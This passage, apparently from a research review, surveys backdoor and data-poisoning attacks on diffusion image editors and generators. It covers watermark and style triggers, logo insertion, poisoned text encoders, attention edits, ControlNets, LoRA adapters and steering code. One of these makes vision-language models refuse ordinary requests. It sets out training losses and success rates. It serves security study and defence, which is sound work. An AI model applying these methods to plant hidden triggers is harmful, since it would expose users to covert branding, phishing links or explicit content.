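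Most photos have been altered in some way before they reach an editor. Chen and colleagues tested their two better watermarks against eight kinds of damage from *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for watermarks. The last column of the table, taken from *WAVES*, shows how often StegaStamp's own reading network still found the mark, averaged over the range of damage strengths and with the same false-alarm limit of one in 1,000.

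| Change to the marked photo | Range of strengths in *WAVES* | ASR, StegaStamp | ASR, RoSteALS | Mark found by StegaStamp's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.6% | 89.4% | – |
| Erasing | 5% to 25% of the area turned grey | 92.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | quality 90 down to 10 | 85.1% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Added noise | standard deviation 0.02 to 0.1 | 81.6% | 61.8% | 100% |
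| Brightness | raised by 20% to 100% | 77.7% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| Contrast | raised by 20% to 100% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 99.8% |
| Blur | kernel of 4 to 20 pixels | 20.1% | 18.6% | 41.4% |
| Resized crop | 10% to 50% of the area removed | 19.7% | 3.2% | 54.0% |
| Rotation | 9 to 45 degrees | 1.9% | 0.6% | 35.7% |

Rotation, cropping and blur are also the hardest changes for StegaStamp's own network to handle, so part of the weakness comes from the watermark. But the editor detects the watermark less reliably than that network in every row. Higher contrast, for example, barely affects StegaStamp's network but stops the backdoor from working in almost a third of photos. The two sets of figures come from separately trained versions of StegaStamp, so small differences between them mean little.

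Erasing and cropping both remove part of the photo, but only cropping stops the trigger. After a crop, the program enlarges what remains to the original size, which changes the pattern's scale and position. This suggests that the trigger can work with part of the pattern missing, as long as the rest stays roughly where it was in training.

Some triggers survive JPEG compression less well. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image classifiers, describes a trigger that alternates from one pixel to the next. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 reduced the trigger's attack success rate to less than 1%, while a coarser version survived milder compression. JPEG discards fine detail first, so StegaStamp and RoSteALS probably put much of their signal into coarser patterns.

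With StegaStamp as the trigger, compression also unexpectedly raised the share of unmarked photos that produced the target (the EAR) from 0% to 8.3%. Perhaps JPEG leaves faint traces that activate the backdoor as the watermark does. Some users might set off this backdoor just by uploading a badly compressed photo.

### Cropped, re-saved and screenshotted photos

The backdoor will probably still work if someone downloads a marked street photo, saves it again as a JPEG and asks the editor to "make it snow", but it will probably fail if they crop the photo first. Cropping will probably also defeat marks that an owner adds to photos to block edits, and anyone can crop a photo before editing it. An editing service could deliberately transform uploads as a defence against backdoors.

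Chen and colleagues give one figure for each kind of damage and don't break it down by strength, which leaves common small adjustments untested. People often rotate a photo by a degree or two to straighten the horizon, but the mildest rotation in *WAVES* is 9 degrees. A light trim at the edges might also do less harm than the average crop.

The watermark-trigger experiments didn't include screenshots. If the photo is displayed at its original size and captured exactly to its edges, the pixels hardly change and the trigger should survive. Usually the screen resizes the photo and the capture includes a border or cuts something off, which resembles a resized crop. Sun and colleagues report that their hidden logos can still work after screenshots and resizing, but the watermark triggers seem to depend much more on scale than a logo, which is recognisable at any size.

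Perhaps the most important gap in the evidence is whether the trigger survives resizing. Phone photos are thousands of pixels wide, so an editor that works at 256 by 256 pixels has to shrink them first. Chen and colleagues resized all their pictures to that size and don't report whether the trigger works if it is added to a large photo before the editor shrinks it. That would be the normal case for an attacker who posts marked photos online.

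### When innocent pictures share the trigger

In *Gungnir*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the artistic style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the trigger, rather than a hidden pattern. They describe the triggered pictures as indistinguishable from clean ones. That is misleading, since anyone can see that a street looks like a Van Gogh, though nothing about the picture suggests tampering.

Researchers attacked image-to-image generation with three versions of Stable Diffusion, but did not test an instruction-following editor. They used another model to repaint ordinary photos in the trigger style, then paired the repainted photos with the attacker's target at a poison rate of 5%. The attack success rate was 61.5%, much lower than for the better watermarks.

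Training with the ordinary loss failed to plant the backdoor and damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed what the denoiser has to predict for a picture in the trigger style. If $x_t$ is the noisy picture and $y$ the target, the denoiser learns to predict

$$r=x_t-y$$

so that subtracting the prediction from the noisy picture leaves the target. The model then produced the target for every input, whatever its style. They attribute this to the noisiest steps, where no style is visible and the denoiser can learn only that noise itself means the target. Their solution was to train the backdoor only on steps with little noise.

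The formula may be one reason for the low ASR. A standard sampler scales the prediction before subtracting it, and $r$ doesn't allow for that. *Parasite* uses a version that does:

$$\epsilon_y=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the sampler's estimate of the finished picture is exactly $y$ with this version, but $y$ plus 0.41 times the noisy picture with *Gungnir*'s. Zhang and colleagues have a different explanation. They say the model often fails to maintain the style during generation, so the backdoor isn't triggered. This is supported by the considerable rise in attack success rate when they added a module that enforces the style.

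A style trigger is easier to deliver than a watermark because many people already have pictures that look like a Van Gogh, so the attacker doesn't have to supply them. But this also means the attacker can't control who activates the backdoor. The model treats an attacker's *Starry Night* the same as anyone else's, so the accidental activation rate for pictures in that style should be about the same as the ASR. If one in 1,000 pictures sent to a service were in the trigger style, a million edits would produce the target about 615 times without the attacker doing anything.

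Zhang and colleagues do not report EAR for ordinary photos or for paintings in similar styles. They report FID on pictures generated from ordinary captions, but few of those would resemble a Van Gogh, so the score is weak evidence about accidental activation. A useful test would include other Van Goghs, paintings by his contemporaries and photos with swirling skies.

The starting picture doesn't have to be in the trigger style. The backdoor also activated when someone asked the model for a picture in that style, because the style then appears during generation. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, since the attack needs no special trigger phrase. But it also makes the backdoor likely to be discovered, because "in the style of Van Gogh" is an obvious thing to ask an image model for.

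*StealthMark* (2026), a paper on ownership marks for models that outline structures in medical images, tested triggers that resemble natural flaws in those images. A black edge, which scans often have anyway, caused false activations in more than 40% of clean images.

Watermarks are much rarer in innocent photos, but the 0% EAR for StegaStamp doesn't prove that accidental activations are negligible. With no failures in 1,000 test photos, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million edits. Those photos also had no watermarks of any kind. Other people could use StegaStamp with their own messages, and an editor trained on only one message might produce the target for any photo with a StegaStamp mark, because its training didn't require it to tell messages apart.

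## What can a triggered editor be made to do?

In almost every attack on an editor described so far, the trigger produced one fixed picture, such as a cat or a hat. An attacker could also choose a target that changes the user's own photo or leaves it alone. If the user asks for snow in a street photo, the editor could return the snowy street in black and white, the same street with a different vehicle or an added logo, or the original photo. The table sorts these targets by how much of the requested edit remains, from least to most.

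| Target | Possible result of "make it snow" | What survives | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture | A cat | Nothing | Editors and text-to-image generators |
| Blank or refused edit | An empty frame, or the photo unchanged | None of the edit, but perhaps the photo | Blank pictures as protection; refusals in models that answer in words |
| Imposed style | The snowy street in black and white | Most of the edit, if the attack works as intended | Editors and generators |
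| Swapped object | Snow, with a bicycle in place of a motorbike | Everything except one object | Generators only |
| Added brand or object | Snow, with a logo on a parked car | The whole edit | Generators only |

### Targets that replace the whole edit

The best-documented target in editors is a fixed picture, which the strongest attacks on InstructPix2Pix produce for more than 95% of triggered inputs. A blank frame is also a fixed picture, so the same training should produce it just as easily. The main published use of blank frames is to protect pictures from editing, which a later section covers. Users might well mistake a blank result for a software fault or a content filter.

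A refusal that returns the photo unchanged is a different training problem, because the target is different for every photo. Nobody appears to have backdoored an editor this way. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It altered the code of models that answer questions about pictures, so that the trigger word "image" shifted the model's internal representation towards a refusal. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL refused 100% of about 26,000 ordinary requests, and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%.

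Briglia and colleagues used the same method to make these models name BMW as the maker of other companies' cars, and to make text-to-image generators add nudity or violence to harmless scenes. They did not test an image editor.

### Styles and swapped objects

Imposing a style appears to be the only partial change anyone has shown in a backdoored editor. Guo and colleagues made InstructPix2Pix return black-and-white pictures for 95% of triggered inputs, but they don't report how many of those pictures also contained the requested edit.

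The evidence for finer changes comes from image generators. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents BadT2I, three attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 that are triggered by an invisible character in the prompt. The pixel attack puts a 128-by-128-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the picture, the object attack replaces one object with another, and the style attack changes the look of the whole picture.

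The pixel attack uses ordinary denoising training on patched pictures. For the other two, Zhai and colleagues used a frozen copy of the clean model as a teacher:

$$L=\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\text{clean}}(z_t,t,c^*)\rVert^2$$

Here $c'$ is a caption with the trigger, and $c^*$ describes what the attacker wants. For example, with a picture of a cat on a sofa, the model in training receives "a dog on a sofa" with the trigger, the teacher receives "a cat on a sofa", and the loss pulls the model's prediction towards the teacher's. Only the animal differs between the captions, so the model learns to change the animal and leave the sofa alone. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions for clean captions close to the teacher's.

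| Level | Target | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Patch with a landscape | 97.8% |
| Pixel | Patch with a drawn face | 88.5% |
| Pixel | Patch with the letter M | 98.8% |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% |
| Style | Black-and-white photo | 75.7% |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% |

The backdoors barely affected ordinary pictures, with FID between 12.75 and 13.44 compared with 12.97 for the clean model. The object attack also worked on a word absent from its training captions, producing a kitten from a prompt with "puppy" and the trigger.

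When Lin and colleagues re-ran BadT2I for their benchmark, they found a wider gap between the levels. The ASR was 99.6% for a patch and 91.3% for a black-and-white style, but only 40.3% for turning a dog into a cat. They suggest that a target is easier to train when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. Adding a patch or a style is compatible with "a dog on a sofa", but replacing the dog with a cat contradicts it.

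Later work on generators extends the range of targets. Lin and colleagues show example pictures in which a trigger turned one dog into three or added a zebra, but they give no success rates. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) includes attacks that change what people or things in a scene are doing and leave the rest unchanged. *BlackMirror* (2026) shows an example of object replacement in which the trigger is "cute dog", a phrase people might type anyway.

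### Adding a brand

Inserting a brand's logo is probably the goal with the clearest commercial motive. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into existing training pictures and left the captions unchanged. Generators fine-tuned on those pictures put the logo on objects such as backpacks, even though the prompt didn't mention the logo. The main version of this attack has no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor.

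They tested eight invented logos on the generator SDXL, using 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney collection and, separately, a set of 78 tarot cards. These are the average shares of generated pictures that contained the logo:

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

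With a trigger, the attack needed far fewer poisoned pictures. In another test, Jang and colleagues put the logo only in pictures of backpacks, so that the word "backpack" became the trigger. When 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, 48.5% of the generated pictures contained the logo, slightly more than when all the training pictures were poisoned and there was no trigger. When 25% were poisoned, 78.5% of the generated pictures contained it.

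A logo detector produced these figures. Human evaluators agreed with 85% of its detections, but they checked only pictures in which it had found a logo, so we don't know how many it missed.

Evaluators flagged few of the poisoned training pictures, even though they knew some had been altered. This supports the claim that a dataset owner could overlook the attack. It doesn't show whether users would notice the logo in the generated pictures, because the evaluators had a copy of the logo and instructions to find it when they examined those.

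### Why a small, plausible change is harder to notice

A user who asks for snow and gets a cat will notice at once, but a Mercedes-Benz is a valid result for "add a car" because the instruction didn't specify a make. The user can check only that the photo now has a car and is otherwise intact. Editors also give different results from one run to the next, so an unexpected detail looks like chance. The bias might become apparent only over many edits, and a single user may never make enough of them.

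Whether users notice a change depends more on whether it contradicts something they know or asked for than on its size. A dog's owner would immediately notice if the editor turned the dog into a cat, even though the change may affect only a small part of the photo.

### CuePoison: when a clean editor reveals a hidden logo

Sun and colleagues made commercial editors produce this kind of plausible change without controlling the editors or the user's instructions. In their attack, CuePoison, the attacker fine-tunes a text-to-image generator to put a faint logo in its pictures, then publishes the generator. For example, a victim might use it to make a picture of "a plate of sushi" that contains a nearly invisible McDonald's logo. When the victim asks Gemini to change the picture's setting to a sushi restaurant, Gemini returns a restaurant with a clearly visible McDonald's logo.

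The attack's success depends on both the picture and the instruction. In the test described earlier, with a Mercedes-Benz logo written directly into the pixels, the logo appeared in 45% of car edits on plain backgrounds but only 1% on textured ones. When the instruction was to add a laptop to the plain pictures instead, the logo appeared in only 3% of edits. The 1% rate also suggests that Gemini rarely puts that logo on a car without a hint. The comparison used only 100 pairs of prompts and one logo.

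Training a generator to add such a faint logo is difficult because the logo contributes very little to the ordinary loss. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a more visible logo and gradually faded it. They also gave more weight to the parts of the picture that it covers:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\lVert \hat v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=1+\lambda M_i$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the network's prediction for part $i$ of the picture and $v_i$ is the correct value. $M_i$ is 1 where the logo is and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ increases as the logo gets fainter. If the logo covers 2% of the picture and the errors are equal everywhere, it accounts for 2% of an unweighted loss. A weight of 49 would raise that to half. Further terms compare the decoded pixels to give the logo the intended brightness and keep the area around it the same.

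They trained six generators, one for each of six patterns. Three were real logos (Apple, Mercedes-Benz and McDonald's), and three were shapes meant to influence how something looks. For example, one shape was meant to make any dragon that the editor draws long and serpentine. These are the average results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Generated pictures that contained the faint pattern | 84.17% |
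| Edits of those pictures in which the pattern became visible, Gemini | 61.45% |
| Edits of those pictures in which the pattern became visible, GPT | 53.23% |
| End-to-end success, counting failures of the generator | 48.13% |

The end-to-end figure overstates the effect of the attack because it includes edits in which the editor would have drawn the pattern anyway. In the user study, CuePoison raised the rate by an average of 39.9 percentage points compared with edits of clean pictures. Since the generator added the pattern to 84.17% of its pictures, the attack accounts for about 34 points end to end.

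All the tested edits were related to the pattern, such as adding a car to a picture with a carmaker's logo. If only one in 20 of a user's edits were related to the pattern, the attack would affect about 1.7% of all that user's edits.

Volunteers failed to notice the pattern before the edit in 63.66% of the successful attacks, but saw it in the rest. Ordinary handling of the pictures also weakens the effect. For patterns written directly into the pixels, Gemini's average increase over clean pictures was 49 points without processing, but 17 points after Sun and colleagues resized the pictures, took screenshots of them or passed them through an image encoder and decoder.

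### Why CuePoison is not a backdoor in the editor

CuePoison does not modify the editor. The editor makes a faint logo in the picture visible because it uses the whole picture as guidance, including details that people overlook. Comparing the editor with a clean copy would therefore not reveal the attack.

The generator has no trigger either, because it adds the pattern to most of its pictures whatever the prompt. CuePoison is best described as poisoning a pipeline, since the attacker changes the output of one tool by tampering with another. Someone who carefully checks their editor could still be affected if they edit pictures from a poisoned generator.

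The attacker also has less control than with a backdoor, which can link any trigger to any target, such as an invisible watermark to a cat. A faint Mercedes-Benz logo can only encourage Mercedes-Benz branding, and only when the edit gives the branding somewhere to appear.

### Why common success measures fail for subtle edits

Chen and colleagues' MSE threshold of 0.1 works when the target is a fixed picture, because a normal edit almost never comes that close to it. It would fail for a small logo. Suppose the target is a snowy street with a logo that covers 1% of the picture and changes those pixel values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same street without the logo has an MSE of 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 and would count as a success, while a picture that has the logo but is 0.35 brighter throughout has an MSE of about 0.12 and would count as a failure.

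Trained classifiers are more flexible, but Zhai and colleagues had to train a separate kind for each level of BadT2I. Their accuracy was above 95% for patches and styles and above 90% for objects. If a classifier is right 90% of the time for pictures both with and without the target, an attack that never works will still get an ASR of 10%. They also trained the object classifier to tell pictures of one object from pictures of another, such as dogs from cats, so it may be unreliable when a picture contains both.

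Measuring only the target also ignores damage to everything else in the picture. Lin and colleagues address this by having GPT-4o write yes-or-no questions about the parts of the prompt that the attacker did not mean to change, then answer them from the picture. The share of "yes" answers is the preservation score. For three attacks that replace a dog with a cat, they found:

| Attack on a generator | ASR, judged by GPT-4o | ASR, judged by an image classifier | Preservation |
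|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.25% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.19% |

RickRolling has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the three, but it loses nearly everything else the user asked for. EvilEdit's ASR also depends heavily on the judge. Lin and colleagues point out that the classifier's categories are often too narrow for the targets because those categories were designed for a different task.

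Multimodal models are not necessarily reliable judges. In the CuePoison tests with GPT-5.1 as the editor, volunteers judged that 19.7% of edits had turned an unnoticed pattern into a visible one. When GPT-5.1 was also the judge, the figure was 42.5%.

### What a test on an editor would need to measure

To demonstrate a subtle backdoor in an editor, researchers would first have to show that the target appears more often with the trigger than without it. They would need to run the same photos and instructions both ways, because editors sometimes add a well-known logo unprompted. They would then have to check whether the editor made the requested edit and preserved the rest of the photo, and whether people noticed the change.

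*VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting pictures from AI editing, contains a suitable measure of whether the editor fulfilled the request. It uses a multimodal model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge whether the edit succeeded, given the original picture, the instruction and the output. If the instruction were "make it snow", a picture of a cat would fail, but a snowy street with an added logo should pass.

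Preservation is harder to measure in an editor than in a generator. Lin and colleagues take their questions from the prompt, but an instruction such as "make it snow" does not mention most of what should stay the same. Researchers would have to compare the output with the original photo and allow for the normal variation between runs of a clean editor. Adding a car would be an easier test than adding snow, because it should leave most of the photo unchanged.

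Each output also needs to pass all the checks. If 80% of outputs contain the logo, 80% fulfil the request and 80% preserve the rest of the image, anywhere from 40% to 80% could do all three.

To test whether people notice triggered edits, researchers should mix them with normal ones and not tell volunteers what to look for. Sun and colleagues asked volunteers about a specific pattern, which probably made it easier to spot than it would be in everyday use. Researchers should also record how often people flag normal edits, because flagging 20% of triggered edits means little if people also flag 20% of normal ones. Ideally, some volunteers would edit their own photos, since they know what was in them.

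## Can a shared component bring a backdoor into an editor?

A shared component can very likely bring a backdoor into an editor, but almost all the evidence comes from image generators. Few developers train a whole editor from scratch. They usually start from a public text-to-image model, keep its encoders, and let users attach extra networks made by strangers. If one of these parts has a backdoor, the editor may inherit it even though the editor's developer did nothing wrong.

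| Part | What a tampered copy can influence | How it could reach an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | What the instruction means to the denoiser | The editor reuses the encoder unchanged |
| Attention layers | How the denoiser responds to particular words | The developer builds the editor from a tampered generator |
| Control network | The layout and content of the result | The user attaches it to the editor |
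| Adapter | Any layer that it adjusts | The user loads it into an editor with matching layers |
| Model code | Any internal calculation | The developer or user runs the supplier's code |

The image encoder can also carry a backdoor, and researchers have studied this as a way to protect photos. Pictures from a poisoned generator can cause a clean editor to produce unintended edits.

### The text encoder

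RickRolling, an attack that Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting published in 2023, changes only the text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough*, the March 2026 study of Stable Diffusion 3, restates its method. The attacker makes two copies of a clean encoder, freezes one as a teacher, $E$, and trains the other, $E'$. If $v$ is a clean prompt, $v'$ the same prompt with the trigger, and $y$ the text the attacker wants the model to follow, the loss is

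$$L=-\cos\big(E'(v),E(v)\big)-\beta\cos\big(E'(v'),E(y)\big)$$

The first term keeps the encoder's output normal on clean prompts. The second makes the encoder pass the rest of the model an encoding of the triggered prompt that resembles that of the target text. The trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter.

*Tuning Just Enough* re-ran the version of the attack that replaces the whole prompt and reported an ASR of 98% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 90% on the larger SDXL. Lin and colleagues list this version under object replacement in their benchmark, although it is meant to discard the rest of the prompt. This probably explains why RickRolling preserved so little of the prompt in their results.

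These tests used generators, not editors, but an editor's structure allows a fairly precise prediction of the backdoor's effect. If the encoder backdoor works perfectly, the denoiser receives the same input as if the user had typed the target text. The triggered editor can therefore do only what a clean editor would do with that text and the same photo, so anyone could estimate the damage by typing the target text into a clean editor, without building a backdoor.

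A backdoored text encoder would have difficulty making an instruction-following editor produce a fixed picture, because the user's photo still enters the denoiser untouched. Suppose the user asks for snow in a street photo and the encoder encodes the request as "a white teapot". The result might be a street with a teapot in it, or a street that hardly changes. Raising the guidance scale for the photo, $s_I$, should weaken the attack further. A target phrased as an edit, such as "make it night", would work better.

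An inpainting model is more vulnerable to a tampered text encoder because the prompt determines what fills the masked region. The encoder could make the model paint a teapot where the user erased the road, though the rest of the street would remain. With SDEdit, the effect should be stronger the more noise the user adds to the photo.

### How many text encoders must be tampered with?

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. *Tuning Just Enough* trained a backdoor into each one separately, then tried every combination of tampered and clean encoders. The number needed depends on the target:

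| Target | Smallest set that works as well as all three | ASR with that set |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | All three | 98% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% |
| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |

Tampering with both CLIP encoders but not T5-XXL replaced the whole prompt only 70% of the time. Extra encoders therefore give some protection against full prompt replacement, but little against a change of object or style.

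The attacker doesn't need to retrain whole encoders either. Small adapters worked about as well as full training and changed at most 11.4 million weights, while the three encoders have 5.6 billion in total.

The evidence that the backdoor left ordinary pictures intact is less clear. FID barely changed, from 24.5 to between 24.3 and 26.0. But for how well pictures match their prompts, the paper reports a score of only 15.2 even for the clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, less than half the 33.1 that *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports for the same model. The two teams used different prompts and may have computed the score differently, so FID is the safer guide.

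*Tuning Just Enough* also describes an earlier attack, TWIST, in which tampering with one of the two text encoders in a FLUX generator was enough to turn a dog into a cat. An editor that reuses that encoder should receive the same altered meaning, but the photo may counteract it. If the instruction is "give the dog a hat", the editor might keep the dog because the photo already shows one and the instruction doesn't ask to change it.

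### The attention layers

EvilEdit, a 2024 attack, changes the cross-attention weights that the denoiser uses to turn each piece of text into the keys and values described earlier. It leaves the text encoder unchanged. After the attack, the trigger words produce nearly the same keys and values as the target words, so the denoiser draws the target. The attack needs no training pictures and, according to the paper's title, takes one second.

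Its reported success varies a lot. Lyu and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while *Tuning Just Enough* measured 100% on the same model but only 46% on SDXL. The benchmark figure given earlier lies between these. Differences in targets and judges account for some of this, but the drop on SDXL suggests that the edit doesn't transfer easily to a different model design.

None of these tests used an editor. InstructPix2Pix was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, and an editor built the same way from a tampered generator would start with the altered weights, but it is hard to predict whether the backdoor would last. Training on hundreds of thousands of edits changes the attention layers, but if the trigger never appears in that data, the training doesn't specifically train against the backdoor. A tampered text encoder is more likely to survive, because developers often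 freeze the encoder while they train the denoiser.

### Networks that read a control picture

A ControlNet is an add-on network that lets the user guide a generator with a second picture, such as a map of the edges in a photo. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the ControlNet adds a signal to the generator's internal calculations at each step of generation. People download these networks separately, and more than 1,100 versions were available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Lapid and Dubin studied them for *Losing Control* (2025).

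To make each poisoned example, the researchers stamped their company's logo on a photo, computed the stamped photo's edge map, and paired that map with a fixed sexual picture. They then trained the ControlNet with the ordinary denoising loss. An attack counted as successful only if a classifier labeled the output explicit and the output resembled the target picture. They used 1,000 training pictures from each of two collections, so a 1% poison rate means ten pictures per collection.

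| Pictures | Generator | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't rise steadily with the poison rate. For Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, ten poisoned pictures gave a higher ASR than a hundred. Each ASR comes from 100 test pictures, and differences between training runs probably matter more here than the poison rate.

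These results are stronger evidence than the hidden-watermark results on InstructPix2Pix that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor. However, the logo covers 10% of the picture and is always in the same corner, so the trigger is easy to learn and to see. Lapid and Dubin also assume an attacker who takes no part in training, but they stopped training early if the attack reached 100% success on a set of validation pictures, which such an attacker couldn't do.

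The backdoor's success also depends on the weight the user gives the ControlNet, which sets how strongly it guides the generator. In models poisoned at 5%, the backdoor almost never worked below a weight of 0.4. Its success rate rose quickly above 0.5 and peaked by 0.7, except on faces with Stable Diffusion 2, where it rose more slowly.

In their main experiments, Lapid and Dubin generate new pictures rather than edit or inpaint existing ones. Still, of the component attacks, theirs is the closest to a photo trigger in an editor. People often combine a ControlNet with SDEdit or inpainting to preserve a photo's structure, and they compute the control picture from that same photo. A visible logo in the photo would then reach the ControlNet through the edge map. A faint watermark probably wouldn't, because edge detectors discard most low-contrast detail.

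The photo being edited would also interfere with the backdoor. In SDEdit, the denoiser starts from a partly noised photo that resembles the street rather than the attacker's picture. In inpainting, pasting the original pixels back would again hide most of the attacker's picture.

### Downloadable adapters

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes a model's behaviour by means of a small extra file. Where the original model uses a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one uses

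$$W+\alpha BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. The user chooses the strength, $\alpha$. The files are typically 2 to 200 megabytes. People share them on sites such as Civitai, usually to add a character or an art style, and often merge several into one.

Planting a backdoor in such a small file is hard if the trigger resembles an ordinary prompt. Lyu and colleagues wanted "car" to produce a car and "cool car" to produce a cat. When they simply trained an adapter on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures, the ASR was about 5%. They explain that the two phrases mean nearly the same thing to the text encoder, so the clean and poisoned examples pull the adapter's few weights in opposite directions.

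Their remedy, MasqLoRA, adds a loss that moves the trigger's text vector towards the target's and away from the ordinary word's:

$$L_{\text{text}}=(1-s_{\text{target}})^2+(1+s_{\text{ordinary}})^2$$

where each $s$ is a cosine similarity with the trigger's vector. They also give poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, which decide the overall layout. With 30% of the examples poisoned, the ASR rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Since the adapter changes the text encoder as well as the denoiser, much of this is RickRolling in a smaller package.

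*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a poisoned adapter after people download it. Its attack, PoisonLoRA, has two forms. In one, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" adds a brand's logo to the picture. In the other, a secret phrase makes the model produce prohibited content, because the adapter changes the keys and values much as EvilEdit does.

They expected users to run the adapter on different models and at different strengths, so they trained it to withstand changes to its own weights. At each step they nudged the weights in the direction that hurt the attack most, by an amount $\rho$, and computed the update from there:

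$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}$$

This favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. The secret-phrase attack uses the same idea without images.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested adapters that insert logos or phishing links into images. They uploaded the adapters to Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese counterpart, and all of them passed the sites' checks. The team kept the files private and deleted them afterwards. On Civitai's own generation service, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time across four base models, including three that the adapters had not been trained on.

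Their claim that the backdoor almost never appears by accident is less well supported. With the logo adapter on Civitai, prompts without the trigger produced the logo in 8% to 24% of pictures above the rate for a clean adapter, depending on the sampler, which is often enough that some users would notice.

They also report an ASR of 100% after merging the adapter with others up to five times, and describe the backdoor as spreading like a virus. That result depends on how people merge the adapters. In separate tests with one adapter, the ASR of three of the four attacks rose from near zero at a strength of 0.5 to over 90% at 1.0. If each merge averaged two adapters, the poisoned one would lose half its strength each time and should soon stop working. The merges in the test therefore probably added the adapters at close to full strength. When a clean adapter had 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned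 one, the phishing trigger worked 29% of the time by itself and 73% of the time when the prompt also contained both adapters' style words.

Neither team's main experiments include an editor. An adapter made for a generator will load into an editor whose layers have the same shapes, and many editors and inpainting models are built from popular generators. The success on unfamiliar base models suggests that a backdoor could carry over, but all those models were generators that expect captions. An editor is trained to follow instructions, and its photo input may keep the result closer to the original. An attacker could avoid this mismatch by training the adapter on an editor, with poisoned triples of photo, instruction and result.

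### The code that defines the model

A downloaded model can include program code as well as weights. Briglia and colleagues altered such code, without retraining anything, for the refusal attack described earlier and for attacks on image generators. For the generators, they first ran the clean model on prompts with and without a concept such as violence, and took the difference between the average internal representations. This difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, gives a steering vector $s$. The altered code adds it at one layer when the trigger is present:

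$$\tilde h=h+s\,T(x)$$

$T(x)$ is practically 1 if the input contains the trigger and practically 0 otherwise, so clean prompts give the usual result.

They put this code in the text encoders and used a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of" as the trigger. A second model judged how many of the pictures generated from harmless MS COCO captions contained the added concept. Without the trigger, fewer than 1% did in every case.

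| Generator | Nudity, with the trigger | Violence, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| FLUX-1 | 90.5% | 91.4% |

Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer models' more expressive text encoders amplify the effect. Another possible reason is that the researchers tampered with both T5 and CLIP in the two newer models, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 has only CLIP.

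Unlike the others, this backdoor reaches an editor through the supplier's code. Fine-tuning a generator into an editor would leave the trigger detector intact, because the detector has no trainable weights. But a developer who takes only the weights and runs them with trusted code from elsewhere would avoid the backdoor. The attack mainly endangers people who run the supplier's code, and ordinary code review often misses this kind of change.

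Adding a direction may also suit editing better than replacing the text. Given the instruction "make it snow", the encoder's output would still include the request for snow, but it would also steer the edit towards the attacker's concept. The photo might weaken that effect, particularly if the concept requires changing people or objects that the instruction doesn't mention. Of these component results, Briglia and colleagues' tests on FLUX-1 are the most relevant to FLUX.1 Kontext, but they cover only text-to-image generation.

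### Tests on the newest designs

Chen and colleagues, who used hidden watermarks to trigger a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix, wrote in 2025 that backdoor research had paid relatively little attention to editing. The component studies from 2026 continue that pattern, since their main experiments include neither FLUX.1 Kontext nor Qwen-Image-Edit, a recent instruction-following editor from Alibaba.

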